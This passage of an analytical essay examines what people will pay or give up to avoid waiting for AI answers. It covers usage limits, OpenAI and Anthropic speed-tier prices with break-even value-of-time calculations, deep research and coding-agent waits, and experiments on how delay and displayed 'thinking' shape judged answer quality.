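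Subscribers who reach a usage limit face another kind of wait. Plus subscribers can wait for their allowance to reset or buy credits to continue, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users* (August 2026). OpenAI also sells some subscribers an instant reset. Someone who sets every task to high effort may wait longer for each answer and then wait hours for the allowance to reset. A person who minds only the second wait might turn the effort down, and in usage data that would look like impatience with slow answers.

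### The November 2026 change

In November 2026, OpenAI prepared to merge the allowance for ordinary ChatGPT conversations with the one for Work and Codex. Instant chats would not count toward the combined allowance, but more complicated tasks would use more of it. OpenAI said most subscribers shouldn't have to wait for a reset more often than before. Eric Hal Schwartz, who reported this in TechRadar's *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'*, expected plenty of paying customers to be unhappy.

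By December 1 the shared allowance applied to Plus, Pro and Business, according to TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’*. OpenAI had also changed how it counted GPT-6.2 usage, after Sottiaux called the earlier calculation a "billing mistake", and subscribers could reach their limits up to 40% faster. If that means each task uses 1.4 times as much as before, an allowance that covered ten tasks now covers about seven.

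One Plus subscriber wrote on Reddit that a quarter of a five-hour allowance had gone in seven minutes. Others asked OpenAI to be more open about how it calculates usage, because they couldn't clearly tell how much work a given amount would cover. Complaints on Reddit come from people annoyed enough to post, so they are a poor guide to how most subscribers felt. But they show a practical problem with treating the allowance as a price, since people can't decide whether an answer is worth the usage if they learn how much it used only after the model has finished.

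Still, the change increased how much of a subscriber's allowance thinking uses relative to an instant reply. A programmer who asks ChatGPT to think hard about a pension plan now has less left for Codex that afternoon, while an Instant answer to the same question uses none of the allowance. If many subscribers responded by lowering the effort on their everyday questions, they valued the extra thinking less than the coding it displaced. OpenAI could check this in its records, ideally among people who don't use GPT-6.2, because it didn't also change their usage rates at about the same time.

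## What people pay to avoid waiting

A speed tier comes close to isolating what people would pay to get an answer sooner, which a monthly fee can't do. Developers who build OpenAI's models into their own software pay by the token instead of by the month. For each request, they can pay more to get the same model's output sooner or pay less to get it later.

Most other comparisons mix the wait with other differences. Moving from Medium to Extra High, or to a new model, also changes the answer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, so a customer who upgraded may have got both a better answer and a shorter wait. Anthropic's developer guide *Fast mode* describes the company's faster tier as the same model in a faster configuration, with no change in its capabilities, so customers who pay extra for it get a shorter wait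 and very little else.

### Six prices for the same model

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and sells it at six speeds. Standard speed costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The table shows OpenAI's list prices for the other speeds as multiples of Standard, and the cost of 20,000 output tokens at each speed.

| Tier | Multiple of Standard | Cost of 20,000 output tokens | When the output arrives |
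|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 0.5 | $0.40 | Normally within 24 hours |
| 8-hour window | 0.6 | $0.48 | Within 8 hours |
| 2-hour window | 0.7 | $0.56 | Within 2 hours |
| Standard | 1 | $0.80 | At normal speed |
| Fast | 2 | $1.60 | At up to 2.5 times normal speed |
| Ultrafast | 3 (6 from March 2027) | $2.40 ($4.80 from March 2027) | Faster than Fast |

From March, the same 20,000 tokens will cost twelve times as much through Ultrafast as through Batch.

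To use Batch, a developer uploads a file of many requests and collects the results later. OpenAI cancels whatever it hasn't finished in time and charges only for the completed part, according to its *Batch API FAQ*. The 2-hour and 8-hour completion windows are for single requests that run in the background while the developer's program checks periodically for the answer. OpenAI introduced these windows on the day it released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a page in the software directory TrustList. Background requests default to "soonest", so a developer has to ask for a window.

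OpenAI is phasing out an older discount called Flex and doesn't offer it on GPT-6.2. According to OpenAI's *Flex processing*, Flex cost the same as Batch, and in return for the discount developers accepted slower responses and occasional refusals when machines were busy. Flex had no deadline, whereas the new windows come with a smaller discount and a time by which to expect the answer.

The two faster tiers are also recent. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that Fast replaced an earlier service, Priority processing, on July 30, 2026. Two weeks later the company announced Ultrafast for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at up to 14 times the Standard speed. The current Ultrafast price for GPT-6.2 Astra is introductory. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, already costs six times the Standard rate on Ultrafast.

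### What the prices imply about an hour

These prices can be turned into a value of time:

**break-even value of time = extra price ÷ time saved**

Suppose a request produces 20,000 output tokens and Standard generates 50 tokens a second. The customer pays $0.80 and waits 400 seconds. If Fast runs at twice the speed, the customer pays $1.60 and waits 200 seconds. The extra $0.80 saves 200 seconds, or $14.40 per hour saved, so Fast is worth buying for anyone who values their time at more than that. At the full 2.5 times the speed, Fast would save 240 seconds and the threshold would fall to $12 an hour.

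OpenAI's price list gives no speed for GPT-6.2 Astra on Ultrafast, but *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (OpenAI, 2026) puts GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second. At that speed, the 20,000 tokens would take 27 seconds. The customer would pay $1.60 more than on Standard to save a little over six minutes, or about $15 per hour saved. From March, that rate would rise to about $39 an hour.

The slow tiers imply much lower values. The 2-hour window saves 24 cents, or about 12 cents an hour if OpenAI uses the whole window. The 8-hour window saves 32 cents, or 4 cents an hour, and Batch saves 40 cents, or less than 2 cents an hour over a full day. These hourly rates are minimums, since a request may finish early. If a request in the 2-hour window took only half an hour, the customer would save about 48 cents per hour of waiting.

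A customer who knows all these options and still picks Standard seems to value the time at between 12 cents and $14.40 an hour. The range is very wide, and the same person could fall at both ends of it, gladly paying for Fast while watching a screen but accepting 12 cents an hour to wait for a job that runs overnight.

Before OpenAI offered these discounts, a developer asked for similar ones in *Need more completion_window options for batching, like 12h or multiple days*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum. The developer proposed 25% off for results within 16 hours, so that a day's work would be ready by the next morning, and 75% off for results that could take many days. OpenAI now gives 30% off for a two-hour wait, which is a larger discount for a much shorter wait than in the first proposal, but it offers no option comparable to the second.

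The calculation above leaves out the cost of the prompt. Fast also doubles the price of input tokens, although reading the prompt accounts for little of the wait. The average request on OpenRouter in late 2025 had about 6,000 prompt tokens and 400 output tokens. On GPT-6.2 Astra, Fast would add 6.4 cents to such a request and save four seconds, or about $58 per hour saved. Discounts for repeated prompts would lower that figure. Still, Fast is a much better deal for someone who sends a short, hard question than for someone who sends a long document and wants a one-paragraph reply.

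### How fast the tiers really are

Fifty tokens a second is a fair assumption for GPT-6 Astra. The cloud company Vercel, which publishes the median speed of requests that pass through its service, listed the model at 47 tokens a second soon after its release and at 62 later. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, measured 54 at the highest effort setting.

The measured gain from Fast is hard to reconcile with the advertised one. On Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* page, the Fast version had a median speed of 84 tokens a second, while the Standard version had 79. At those speeds, 20,000 tokens would take 238 seconds instead of 253. They would cost $2 with Fast and $1 at the Standard price of $50 per million output tokens, so the customer would pay an extra dollar to save 15 seconds, or about $240 per hour saved.

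That comparison probably makes Fast look worse than it is. Different customers sent the two sets of requests, and the Standard figure may include requests that ran on other companies' servers. Standard speed also varied between 47 and 79 tokens a second over the autumn, so the gap on any one day depends heavily on how busy the ordinary machines are. Fast also offers some protection from slow days. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* gives a target of more than 80 tokens a second 99% of the time, and some large customers can claim credits if the company misses it. GPT-6 Astra has no such guarantee, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode*. When a customer's traffic grows too quickly, OpenAI may run some Fast requests at Standard speed, for which it charges the Standard price.

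The assumed speed of 50 tokens a second may be badly out of date for GPT-6.2 Astra. In Vercel's later list, the model with the same price and release date ran at 313 tokens a second, though that figure may include requests on the faster tiers. If Standard is that fast, it takes 64 seconds to produce the 20,000 tokens, and Fast, at twice the speed, saves 32 seconds. The premium stays at 80 cents however fast Standard is, so the threshold rises from $14.40 to about $90 an hour.

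### Anthropic's price cut

On February 7, 2026, Anthropic began selling a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that it described as 2.5 times faster. Fast mode cost $30 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, six times the normal prices of $5 and $25 (Willison, 2026, *Claude*). An introductory discount halved the fast-mode prices until February 16.

With Opus 4.8, Anthropic cut the price of fast mode to $10 and $50, twice the standard rate. *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*, an article on the site FindSkill, quotes Anthropic calling the new price "three times cheaper" than before, and warns that fast mode still costs more than the ordinary model. Fast mode for Opus 5 was also priced at twice the standard rate. For Opus 5.5, the latest Opus model with a fast mode, Anthropic charges $8 and $40.

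The premium fell by more than the price did. For 20,000 output tokens, again assuming a standard speed of 50 tokens a second and a fast speed of 125:

| Fast-mode price | Extra cost | Time saved | Break-even value of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times standard (Opus 4.6) | $2.50 | 240 seconds | $37.50 an hour |
| 3 times standard (opening discount) | $1.00 | 240 seconds | $15.00 an hour |
| 2 times standard (Opus 4.8) | $0.50 | 240 seconds | $7.50 an hour |

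OpenAI's terms for faster answers also improved. When it released GPT-5.5, Fast mode in its coding assistant Codex offered 1.5 times the speed for 2.5 times the price, according to Brave New Coin's *OpenAI ships GPT-5.5 as agentic AI race turns into a weekly sprint*. By the end of July, developers could get up to 2.5 times the speed from GPT-5.6 Sol for twice the price.

Anthropic may have cut the price because few customers were willing to pay six times as much, because it found a cheaper way to run the fast version, or because it wanted to attract customers from OpenAI. We can't tell which from the prices alone.

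Anthropic also warns that fast mode mainly raises output speed and does little for the time to first token. If a model begins its answer two seconds after the request and then writes 500 tokens at 50 a second, the user waits 12 seconds for the full answer. Fast mode would cut that to six, but the first word would still appear after two. Anthropic presumably uses "first token" to mean the first one the model generates, even if the user never sees it. So when a model generates thousands of hidden reasoning tokens before its answer, fast mode should also make the first visible word appear sooner.

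### Who buys speed

A posted price shows only what a seller charges. To know what people would pay, we need to know how many buy at that price, and companies rarely publish that.

OpenRouter is a partial exception, because it listed the fast version of Opus 4.6 as a separate model and published its daily traffic. OpenRouter's *Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.6 (Fast)* page showed 353 million prompt tokens and 4.87 million output tokens in a day at one reading, and 562 million and 4.5 million at another. So some customers paid six times the normal price after the opening discount had ended.

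OpenRouter was already handling more than 1 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. The fast version's traffic on these two days was roughly 0.04% to 0.06% of that volume. But most of that volume went to models with no fast mode, or to cheap models whose users would never have considered Opus, so it would be more useful to compare the fast version with the ordinary version of Opus 4.6 on the same days.

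Customers who bought fast mode paid the premium mostly on input, the text that the model reads, which fast mode isn't designed to speed up. On the day with 353 million prompt tokens, the premium over the standard price was about $9,400 before any discount for repeated prompts, and 94% of it was for input. At the speeds assumed above, fast mode saved about 16 hours across all requests, so each hour saved cost about $580. Discounts for repeated prompts could reduce that figure several-fold, but it would still be far above the $37.50 in the table. Either these customers had very urgent work, or they didn't calculate what they were paying per hour saved.

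Even this limited source of data ended on September 1, 2026, when OpenRouter began treating fast mode for Opus 5 as a setting on the ordinary model instead of a separate listing.

Most buyers of speed are developers, whose reasons differ from those of a person chatting. OpenAI recommends Fast for apps with regular traffic and users waiting for replies. It suggested Ultrafast for diagnosing outages, checking suspicious transactions, handling customer calls, and running online shops whose customers are still deciding. In all these cases, a company pays to shorten someone else's wait. It may do so because it has found that slow replies lose customers, or just because it fears they will.

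A developer can also switch a whole project to Fast, and every request then uses it unless someone specifies otherwise. Since October 2026, organizations have been able to restrict which tiers their projects use. So a request may use Fast without anyone having chosen it for that question, and a team on Standard may not have been allowed to use Fast.

Ordinary subscribers can also buy speed, though the price is less visible. According to the investment app INDmoney, people who use credits for ChatGPT Work pay 2.5 times the usual rate for GPT-6 Astra in Fast mode. The $500 Pro plan includes Ultrafast access. Because faster answers use up credits or an allowance, they leave less for other tasks, just as higher effort does.

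### Why posted prices are an imperfect guide

Slow service is cheaper to provide, so part of each price difference would exist even if customers didn't care about waiting. A server can generate tokens for many requests at once, and adding more requests lowers the cost of each token but makes every customer wait longer for the next one. *PolyServe (2025)*, a paper on running language models at several speeds, argues that prices based on speed would reflect these costs well.

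Longer deadlines also save the company money by letting it run requests at night, when machines would otherwise be idle. *Completion windows*, documentation from Sail, a smaller provider, says Sail offers similar discounts because the extra time lets it place work on more efficient machines. OpenAI's 40% discount for an eight-hour deadline may therefore reflect the value of using idle machines at night more than people's dislike of waiting.

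Capacity for the fastest services is scarce. OpenAI first opened Ultrafast to a few selected customers and promised to admit more as capacity grew. Anthropic sets a separate limit on fast-mode requests, and a developer who exceeds it gets an error message with a suggested time to try again. The developer can then wait or run the request at standard speed immediately. When capacity runs short, some people who would pay the posted price can't buy as much as they want, so sales understate demand.

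The same person may also value speed differently from one task to the next. *PolyServe* contrasts a social media company that answers its users live with a research team that is testing prompts on the same model and can wait. A single average of what people pay for speed would hide most of this variation.

A controlled experiment could get around these problems, but there seem to be no published experiments on paying for a faster AI answer. *PRISM-X (2026)*, a study of personalized AI models, used a method that would suit such an experiment. After each of four conversations, participants stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to the assistant they had just used. The researchers then picked one assistant at random. Anyone whose bid was at least the researchers' cost of providing it got access at that cost, and anyone who bid less paid nothing and got no access.

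The bid can't change the price, so people have no reason to bid more or less than the assistant is worth to them. Suppose it is worth £3 a week to someone. If that person bids £1 and the price turns out to be £2, they miss a bargain. If they bid £5 and the price is £4, they pay more than it is worth to them. The researchers first explained this to participants and tested them on worked examples.

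*PRISM-X* measured the value of different assistants, so its results don't apply to speed. But researchers could use the same procedure to sell people faster delivery of the same answer. Participants would have to sit through some of the waits, because people may be poor judges of how much a six-minute delay will bother them.

### More thinking and less waiting

On all these price lists, the same tokens cost less the longer the customer agrees to wait. Sellers may offer the discounts because slower service costs them less to provide, but that doesn't explain why anyone buys Fast when Standard would deliver the same answer for half the money. Some buyers want a steadier speed more than a higher one, but the rest are paying to avoid the longer wait, which means they see it as a drawback.

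Customers can want to avoid waiting and still pay for more reasoning, which makes the wait longer, because they value the extra work enough to accept the delay. Artificial Analysis found that the average cost of a task on GPT-6 Astra varied up to fourfold between effort settings, starting at 82 cents for the lowest. A developer with a hard problem can choose both the highest setting and Fast, paying extra for more reasoning and for a quicker answer.

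Greater speed can even increase demand for reasoning. Suppose a customer values waiting time at $30 an hour, and 20,000 tokens of reasoning would make an answer worth $3.50 more to them. On GPT-6.2 Astra at Standard, with the speeds assumed earlier, the reasoning costs 80 cents and adds 400 seconds of waiting, valued at $3.33. The total of $4.13 exceeds the benefit, so the customer does better without the reasoning. At Fast, the reasoning costs $1.60 and adds 200 seconds of waiting, valued at $1.67. The total falls to $3.27, so the customer should buy it.

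OpenAI described a similar effect among its own researchers, who commonly started a set of experiments in the evening and read the results in the morning. The company expected Ultrafast to let them fit several rounds into a working day.

The customer in the example could also do something else during the 400-second wait. If the customer then loses almost nothing by waiting, the same reasoning is worth buying at Standard for 80 cents, without paying for speed.

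## Waiting at the screen and waiting in the background

Someone who gets annoyed when a chatbot takes 20 seconds to reply may happily order a research report that takes 20 minutes. During a chat, they usually sit and watch the screen, but they can answer email or go to lunch while the report is being prepared.

### What a wait costs

A simple model counts the user's attention instead of the elapsed time:

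**cost of a wait = value of time × (minutes attended + minutes lost in switching back) + cost of missing a deadline**

Minutes attended are those the user spends watching the screen or otherwise tied to the task. Minutes lost in switching back are those the user spends dropping the other activity and remembering what the request was for. The last term is zero if nothing depends on when the answer arrives. If the answer might be late, the term is the harm from lateness multiplied by the chance that the answer is late.

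Suppose a user values their time at $40 an hour. A report that takes 15 minutes to generate costs $10 of the user's time if they watch the screen throughout. If they watch for one minute, leave, and later need two minutes to remember where they were, it costs $2. That cost is the same if the report takes an hour.

A single 20-second wait costs only 22 cents, which is too little to explain why people resent it. But a conversation may have 15 such waits, which add up to five minutes and $3.33. If leaving the screen and coming back takes three minutes of attention, it's only worth leaving for waits longer than that. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) cite an old guideline that attention drifts after about ten seconds. A user who waits 20 seconds can therefore lose concentration without gaining any useful time.

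People may also compare the wait with the time the alternative would take. When Google launched Deep Research, Citron promised hours of research in minutes. According to a footnote, Google compared the time a person would need to read everything the tool browsed with the average time the tool took to write a report. Few people would read all those pages, so the comparison exaggerates the time saved. Still, 20 minutes seems short to someone who expected to spend an afternoon on the question, whereas the alternative to a chat reply may be a web search that takes a few seconds.

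### How deep research lets people leave

Google built its version so that users don't have to wait at the screen. According to Google's product page, *Deep Research*, they can switch to another app or even turn off the computer, and they get a notification on their next visit. If something goes wrong, the software can recover without restarting the whole task, which is useful when the user is away.

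In January 2026, Google told users in *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* to expect a report in about 5 to 10 minutes, or longer for complex topics. Phone notifications could appear even on a locked screen. Google limited how many reports a person could request each day and how many could run at once.

OpenAI's version showed a summary of its steps and sources in a sidebar while it ran. OpenAI described it as very compute intensive and at first offered it only to Pro subscribers. The monthly limits then rose quickly, as OpenAI's updates and eWeek's *OpenAI Expands Deep Research to All Paying ChatGPT Users* record:

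| Date | Free | Plus | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | none | none | 100 |
| Late February 2025 | none | 10 | 120 |
| April 24, 2025 | 5 | 25 | 250 |

The April increase relied on a cheaper, lightweight version, which took over when a user ran out of full reports. Limits still vary by plan, and a counter in ChatGPT shows how many tasks remain.

A Plus subscriber who ordered all 25 reports and watched each one for 15 minutes would have spent more than six hours a month watching. At $40 an hour, that time is worth $250, on top of the $20 subscription. Leaving each time, as in the example above, would have cut the value of the time spent to $50. Few people would probably use the full allowance if they had to watch.

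These limits show how much the companies were willing to supply. OpenAI's launch post, its updates, and OpenAI's and Google's help pages don't give the number of people who use deep research. So we can't learn from them how many people accept a 20-minute wait or request a second report after the first.

Both companies now involve the user more at the start of the run. ChatGPT now proposes an editable research plan, as Gemini does, and may ask clarifying questions first, according to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*.

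Some people also want to step in during the run, as ChatGPT now allows. Users of such tools who were studied in *InterDeepResearch* (2026) were willing to let the software work alone for a while, but they wanted to pause a run, change its priorities or add requirements partway through. According to the study, most commercial tools showed too little of the process for users to follow the details they cared about.

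Google sells developers a different version of Deep Research for each kind of wait. According to its developer guide, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, the ordinary version is designed for speed and suits apps that show results to a user as they arrive, while Deep Research Max is meant for automated work where thoroughness matters most. Both must run in the background, and Google's sample code checks every ten seconds whether the report is ready.

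### What people do during long runs

There is more evidence about how people behave with coding agents, which write and test software for a user. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code works for a median of about 45 seconds before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Only the very longest runs resembled deep research in length. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses a different set of Claude Code data, reports that the longest 0.1% of runs lasted more than an hour.

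So under the model above, most waits for Claude Code are too short for the user to leave. These figures measure only how long the software worked, so someone may have watched a 45-minute run from start to finish.

Experienced users gave Claude Code more freedom but also interrupted it more. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Turning off these approvals makes it practical to leave, since by default the agent stops before each action. Yet users interrupted about 9% of runs when they were experienced, up from 5% when they were new, so many experienced users were evidently still watching.

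Impatience caused only a minority of the interruptions. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 17% share also holds for experienced users, they interrupted about 1.5% of their runs for these reasons. This low rate may reflect patience, but it may also reflect users being away from the screen while Claude worked.

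The awkward waits last a minute or two. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of agents, then observed 16 people using agents to make short videos or simple web apps. With the ordinary interface, the median wait was 76 seconds. Participants left the agent's tab in 26 of 56 waits and spent 35% of the waiting time in other tabs.

At $40 an hour, watching a 76-second run costs 84 cents, and leaving costs $2 if it takes the three minutes assumed above. People left anyway, partly because they couldn't tell how long they would have to wait. One interviewee said a task might take five seconds or an hour. Someone who expects to wait ten minutes is being sensible if they leave after 20 seconds, even if the agent finishes a minute later.

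Leaving also freed less attention than the model assumes. Participants kept wondering whether the agent had finished, got stuck or needed something from them. One said "your vigilance is everywhere". If a user checks on a 15-minute report four times, and each check takes a minute of attention, the cost rises from $2 to $4.67. A reliable notification can remove most of that extra cost, which is probably one reason people find a report easier to leave than a coding agent.

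People also didn't always use the time well. Seven of the 12 people Pu and colleagues interviewed mentioned looking at their phones or social media, and some regretted it. The researchers also tested Sidecar, a chat panel beside the agent that let users ask about the run and develop ideas for the next step. With Sidecar, time in other tabs fell to 13%, and participants said they made more progress while waiting. But their median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 on a seven-point scale, and some people would rather not work while they wait.

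Other users start more agents while they wait. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 developers at Microsoft's research division who regularly ran several coding sessions at once. Eight of them typically ran three. Developers usually started another session because they were idle while one agent worked. The researchers recruited people who had this habit, so the interviews can't show how common it is.

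Running more agents doesn't proportionally reduce the time lost to waiting per agent, because the developer also has to coordinate and monitor the sessions. All 14 developers described this extra effort. One couldn't remember what instructions an agent had received. Another found that when two sessions changed overlapping code, reconciling the results took longer than doing the tasks one after the other. In the model, each extra session adds switching time, which can grow if the sessions are easy to confuse.

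The best source of evidence on people abandoning a run is DSArena, a website where users submit a dataset and a question, get two complete analyses from different AI models, and vote for one. The runs averaged 12 minutes. In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 2,038 votes and found that the slower analysis won 69.3% of the time. Longer runs still had an advantage after the researchers accounted for which models were competing and for features such as the number of charts and tables. When users gave a reason for their vote, they cited completeness 60.9% of the time and speed only 11.1% of the time.

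This is good evidence that people value what longer runs produce. It is weaker evidence that they don't mind the wait, because they voted after it was over. In DSArena's logs, some users also stopped an unfinished run once the other analysis was ready, and 80.6% of those stops came within ten minutes. These users already had one complete analysis, so they gave up only what the second might have added. Someone with no analysis yet might have waited longer. The figure also excludes everyone who let both runs finish, so it doesn't measure what share of users lost patience.

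Sun and colleagues suggest delivering an early report with the main findings and then extending it, so that users could read that version before deciding whether to keep waiting.

### When leaving goes wrong

The report costs $2 only if the run goes well. If the agent misunderstands the question, the user might spend ten minutes reading the report before noticing, and then have to start another run, leave and come back. That takes 16 minutes of attention in total, or $10.67, slightly more than it would have cost to watch a successful run from start to finish.

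Watching for an extra three minutes at the start might catch the mistake. That costs $2 every time and, when it works, saves ten minutes of reading and two of switching back, worth $8. It is worthwhile only if more than one run in four goes wrong in a way that shows early. Checking a plan before the run is a better use of time. If the check takes one minute and catches the same mistakes, it is worthwhile when more than one run in 12 would otherwise go wrong.

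Users can't catch a false claim by reading the plan if the agent picks up the claim later. OpenAI's user guide *Deep research* (2025) advises checking key claims and inspecting citations before relying on a report. Twenty minutes of checking costs $13.33, more than six times the cost of the background wait, and users have to do it whether or not they watched the run.

People may also fail to notice that a report is wrong. Sun and colleagues had three language models judge 500 of the DSArena pairs. In 37 of them, the models agreed that one report was more correct while the other had better charts, and users chose the more correct report in only 15. The sample is small, and the models may have misjudged some pairs. But if users miss errors, they will remember the wait as less of a loss than it was.

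Suppose the agent stops to ask a question three minutes into a 15-minute run, and the user comes back after 15 minutes expecting a report. The agent still has 12 minutes of work to do, so the report arrives after about 27 minutes. If ChatGPT or Gemini had alerted the user at once, the report would have arrived after about 16. The attention cost is roughly $4 in both cases, because the user has to return twice and spend a minute answering. The alert shortens the wait by 11 minutes, but it may interrupt the user at a bad moment.

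Harder tasks make this more likely. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and another 12% of stops were to request missing passwords or access. It could ask some of these questions before the user leaves, as deep research tools do, but a choice between approaches may not come up until the work is under way.

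The developers in *ParallelPilot* sometimes found an agent waiting for an answer to a question that nobody had seen. Long and colleagues built a tool that helped developers plan their agent sessions, kept a record of each session and flagged those that needed attention. In a test with 16 developers, they completed 63% more tasks in a given time with the tool, but did not feel significantly more in control of the agents.

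A deadline can make a report expensive even when the run goes smoothly. Suppose the user has a meeting in 25 minutes, there is a 20% chance that the report will take longer than that, and going in without it would cost $50. The deadline adds $10 to the report's expected cost, raising it from $2 to $12. An ordinary chat answer that takes one minute of attention costs $0.67, so the report has to be worth at least $11.33 more than that answer for the user to be better off choosing it. If the meeting is the next day, the report costs $2 again, and the user might accept a longer wait in return for a discount.

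An average is little help here, because the user needs to know how much run times vary. OpenAI originally gave a range of 5 to 30 minutes, so a run could finish before or after the deadline. Its help page now recommends search or standard chat when time is critical.

The model also leaves out work that can't continue until the result arrives. The OpenAI researchers who ran experiments overnight slept through the wait, so it took none of their attention, but they could try only one set of ideas a day.

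Tolerance of background waits therefore shows that people accept delay when it takes little of their attention and nothing urgent depends on it, not that they like a slower pace. Some developers were used to background waits because they ran several agents at once, but they had started doing that to avoid being idle. "I don't wanna wait sequentially for things to happen," one of them told Long and colleagues.

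## How a delay changes the judged quality of an answer

DSArena users may have voted for the slower of two analyses because it was better, or partly because it took longer. A reasoning model usually takes longer to answer, and the extra working can improve the answer while the extra wait can make it seem more carefully considered. To separate these effects, researchers keep the model the same and change only the delay.

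Suppose people rate a fast model's answers 5.8 out of 7 after two seconds, and a reasoning model's answers 6.4 after 20 seconds. If they rate the fast model's answers 6.1 when a researcher holds them back for 20 seconds, half of the 0.6-point gain came from the longer wait rather than from better answers.

### The same model at three speeds

Tan and colleagues ran the most direct test of this. They recruited 240 American adults who used AI assistants at least once a month and gave them a chat window that ran GPT-4o. The software held back each answer so that its first word appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the person's group. It displayed the answer at 25 tokens a second in every group.

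Each participant completed three tasks. These included writing a slogan for a school collaboration platform in the creation groups, and improving an email to a friend who was thinking of leaving a marketing job to become an artist in the advice groups. Participants then rated the answers on seven qualities, each on a seven-point scale.

The average thoughtfulness rating was 5.76 after a 2-second delay, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20 seconds. Usefulness ratings were higher at 9 seconds than at 2 (6.44 against 6.19), but usefulness ratings at 20 seconds did not differ reliably from either. The delay had no reliable effect on ratings of trust, clarity, relevance, how well the model seemed to understand the task, or whether the answers met expectations.

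The gain in thoughtfulness was about a third of a point, or roughly a third of the typical spread between participants, and nearly all of it appeared with a delay of nine seconds. With seven ratings, one or two can differ by luck. Under a standard correction for this, a result counts only if it would turn up less than 0.7% of the time when the delay had no effect. Thoughtfulness just about meets that standard, but usefulness, at 2.8%, does not, so the finding about thoughtfulness is safer.

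Many participants didn't notice the delay. When Tan and colleagues asked, 27% of the 2-second group said they had noticed one, compared with 66% at 9 seconds and 82% at 20. Of the 140 people who had noticed, 43 took the delay as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, while 63 said it made little or no difference. About 14% said a wait was fine if the answer was good, and another 14% suspected a technical problem. One person in the 20-second advice group wrote that the wait "made me question if my internet cut off". In that group, only about 6% of those who noticed the delay, or roughly two people, said a good answer justified it.

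The delay didn't change how many requests people sent. They averaged fewer than six in a session that typically lasted 25 minutes, so the 20-second group waited about 100 seconds longer in total than the 2-second group. But the experiment gave people few ways to show impatience. Tan and colleagues paid $4 for completing the study and offered no faster option. Participants couldn't send, edit or regenerate a request, or start a new chat, until the current answer was finished. They never waited more than 20 seconds for an answer to begin, whereas a deep research report takes minutes.

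Participants didn't choose how long to wait, so the experiment measures how people perceive an answer after a delay, not their willingness to wait. Someone who found the nine-second answers more thoughtful might still have picked the two-second ones if told that the same model wrote both and that the extra seven seconds added nothing.

### When people can watch the work

The chat window in that experiment showed only a pulsing cursor during the wait. Commercial chatbots often show more, such as a summary of the model's reasoning or a list of the websites it has searched, which can also affect people's judgments.

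Ryan Buell and Michael Norton studied the effect of showing users a website's search in progress in 2011, long before today's chatbots. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes their finding that users of simulated travel and dating websites valued the service more if they watched a display of the search than if they got identical results immediately. Buell and Norton called this the labor illusion. Changing the number of sites the software actually searched did not affect how much people valued the service.

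Some people preferred a slower website that displayed its work to an instant one. But when Buell and Norton varied the wait from 10 to 60 seconds, people tended to value the service less as the wait grew, with or without the display. People gave credit for work they could see, and the wait helped only because it left time to show that work.

*Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar display in a chatbot that gave personal advice. Each of the 234 participants described a habit they wanted to improve and a situation that had brought up difficult feelings, and the chatbot gave a short suggestion for each. In two of the three groups, a panel of "thinking" appeared for five seconds before the suggestion. The thinking emphasized emotional support for 77 people and expert knowledge for 80. The other 77 saw no thinking.

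The panel was not a record of how the model reached its suggestion. The researchers had GPT-4o write a sentence or two about the chatbot's values and intentions, then used the same instructions in all three groups to generate the advice. The average ratings were:

| Rating | Supportive thinking | Expert thinking | No thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
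| Empathy (0–100) | 55.6 | 52.2 | 45.8 |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 |
| Wish to talk to it again (1–7) | 4.36 | 4.24 | 3.79 |

Compared with no thinking, expert thinking reliably raised the score for understanding and trust, and supportive thinking raised ratings of empathy and warmth. Neither reliably changed ratings of competence or of the wish to talk to the chatbot again, which is the closest of these ratings to a measure of demand. The score for understanding and trust is also weaker evidence about trust, because three of its four questions were about whether the chatbot understood the person's goals, needs or intentions, and only one was about trust.

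Cox and colleagues asked about willingness to follow the advice only in an open-ended question, so there is no score to compare. Some people in both groups that saw thinking wrote that the display made them more willing. Others found the expert version cold and were less inclined to follow its advice. One participant who saw no thinking called the advice good but expected to ignore it out of "boredom and carelessness". Cox and colleagues did not check what participants did afterwards.

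The group shown no thinking text also skipped the five-second wait, so its lower scores could be due to the missing text, the missing panel or the missing delay. Supportive thinking scored 49 out of 100 for emotional responsiveness and expert thinking scored 39, a difference that is only just statistically significant. Both thinking groups waited equally long, so that gap must come from the words.

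Some participants also expected a detailed, personal answer after reading the displayed thinking and were disappointed by a basic one. One participant found the chatbot irritating because it took too long. The researchers tried GPT-5 for the experiment but decided that its replies were too slow for a flowing conversation.

### The same words, streamed or all at once

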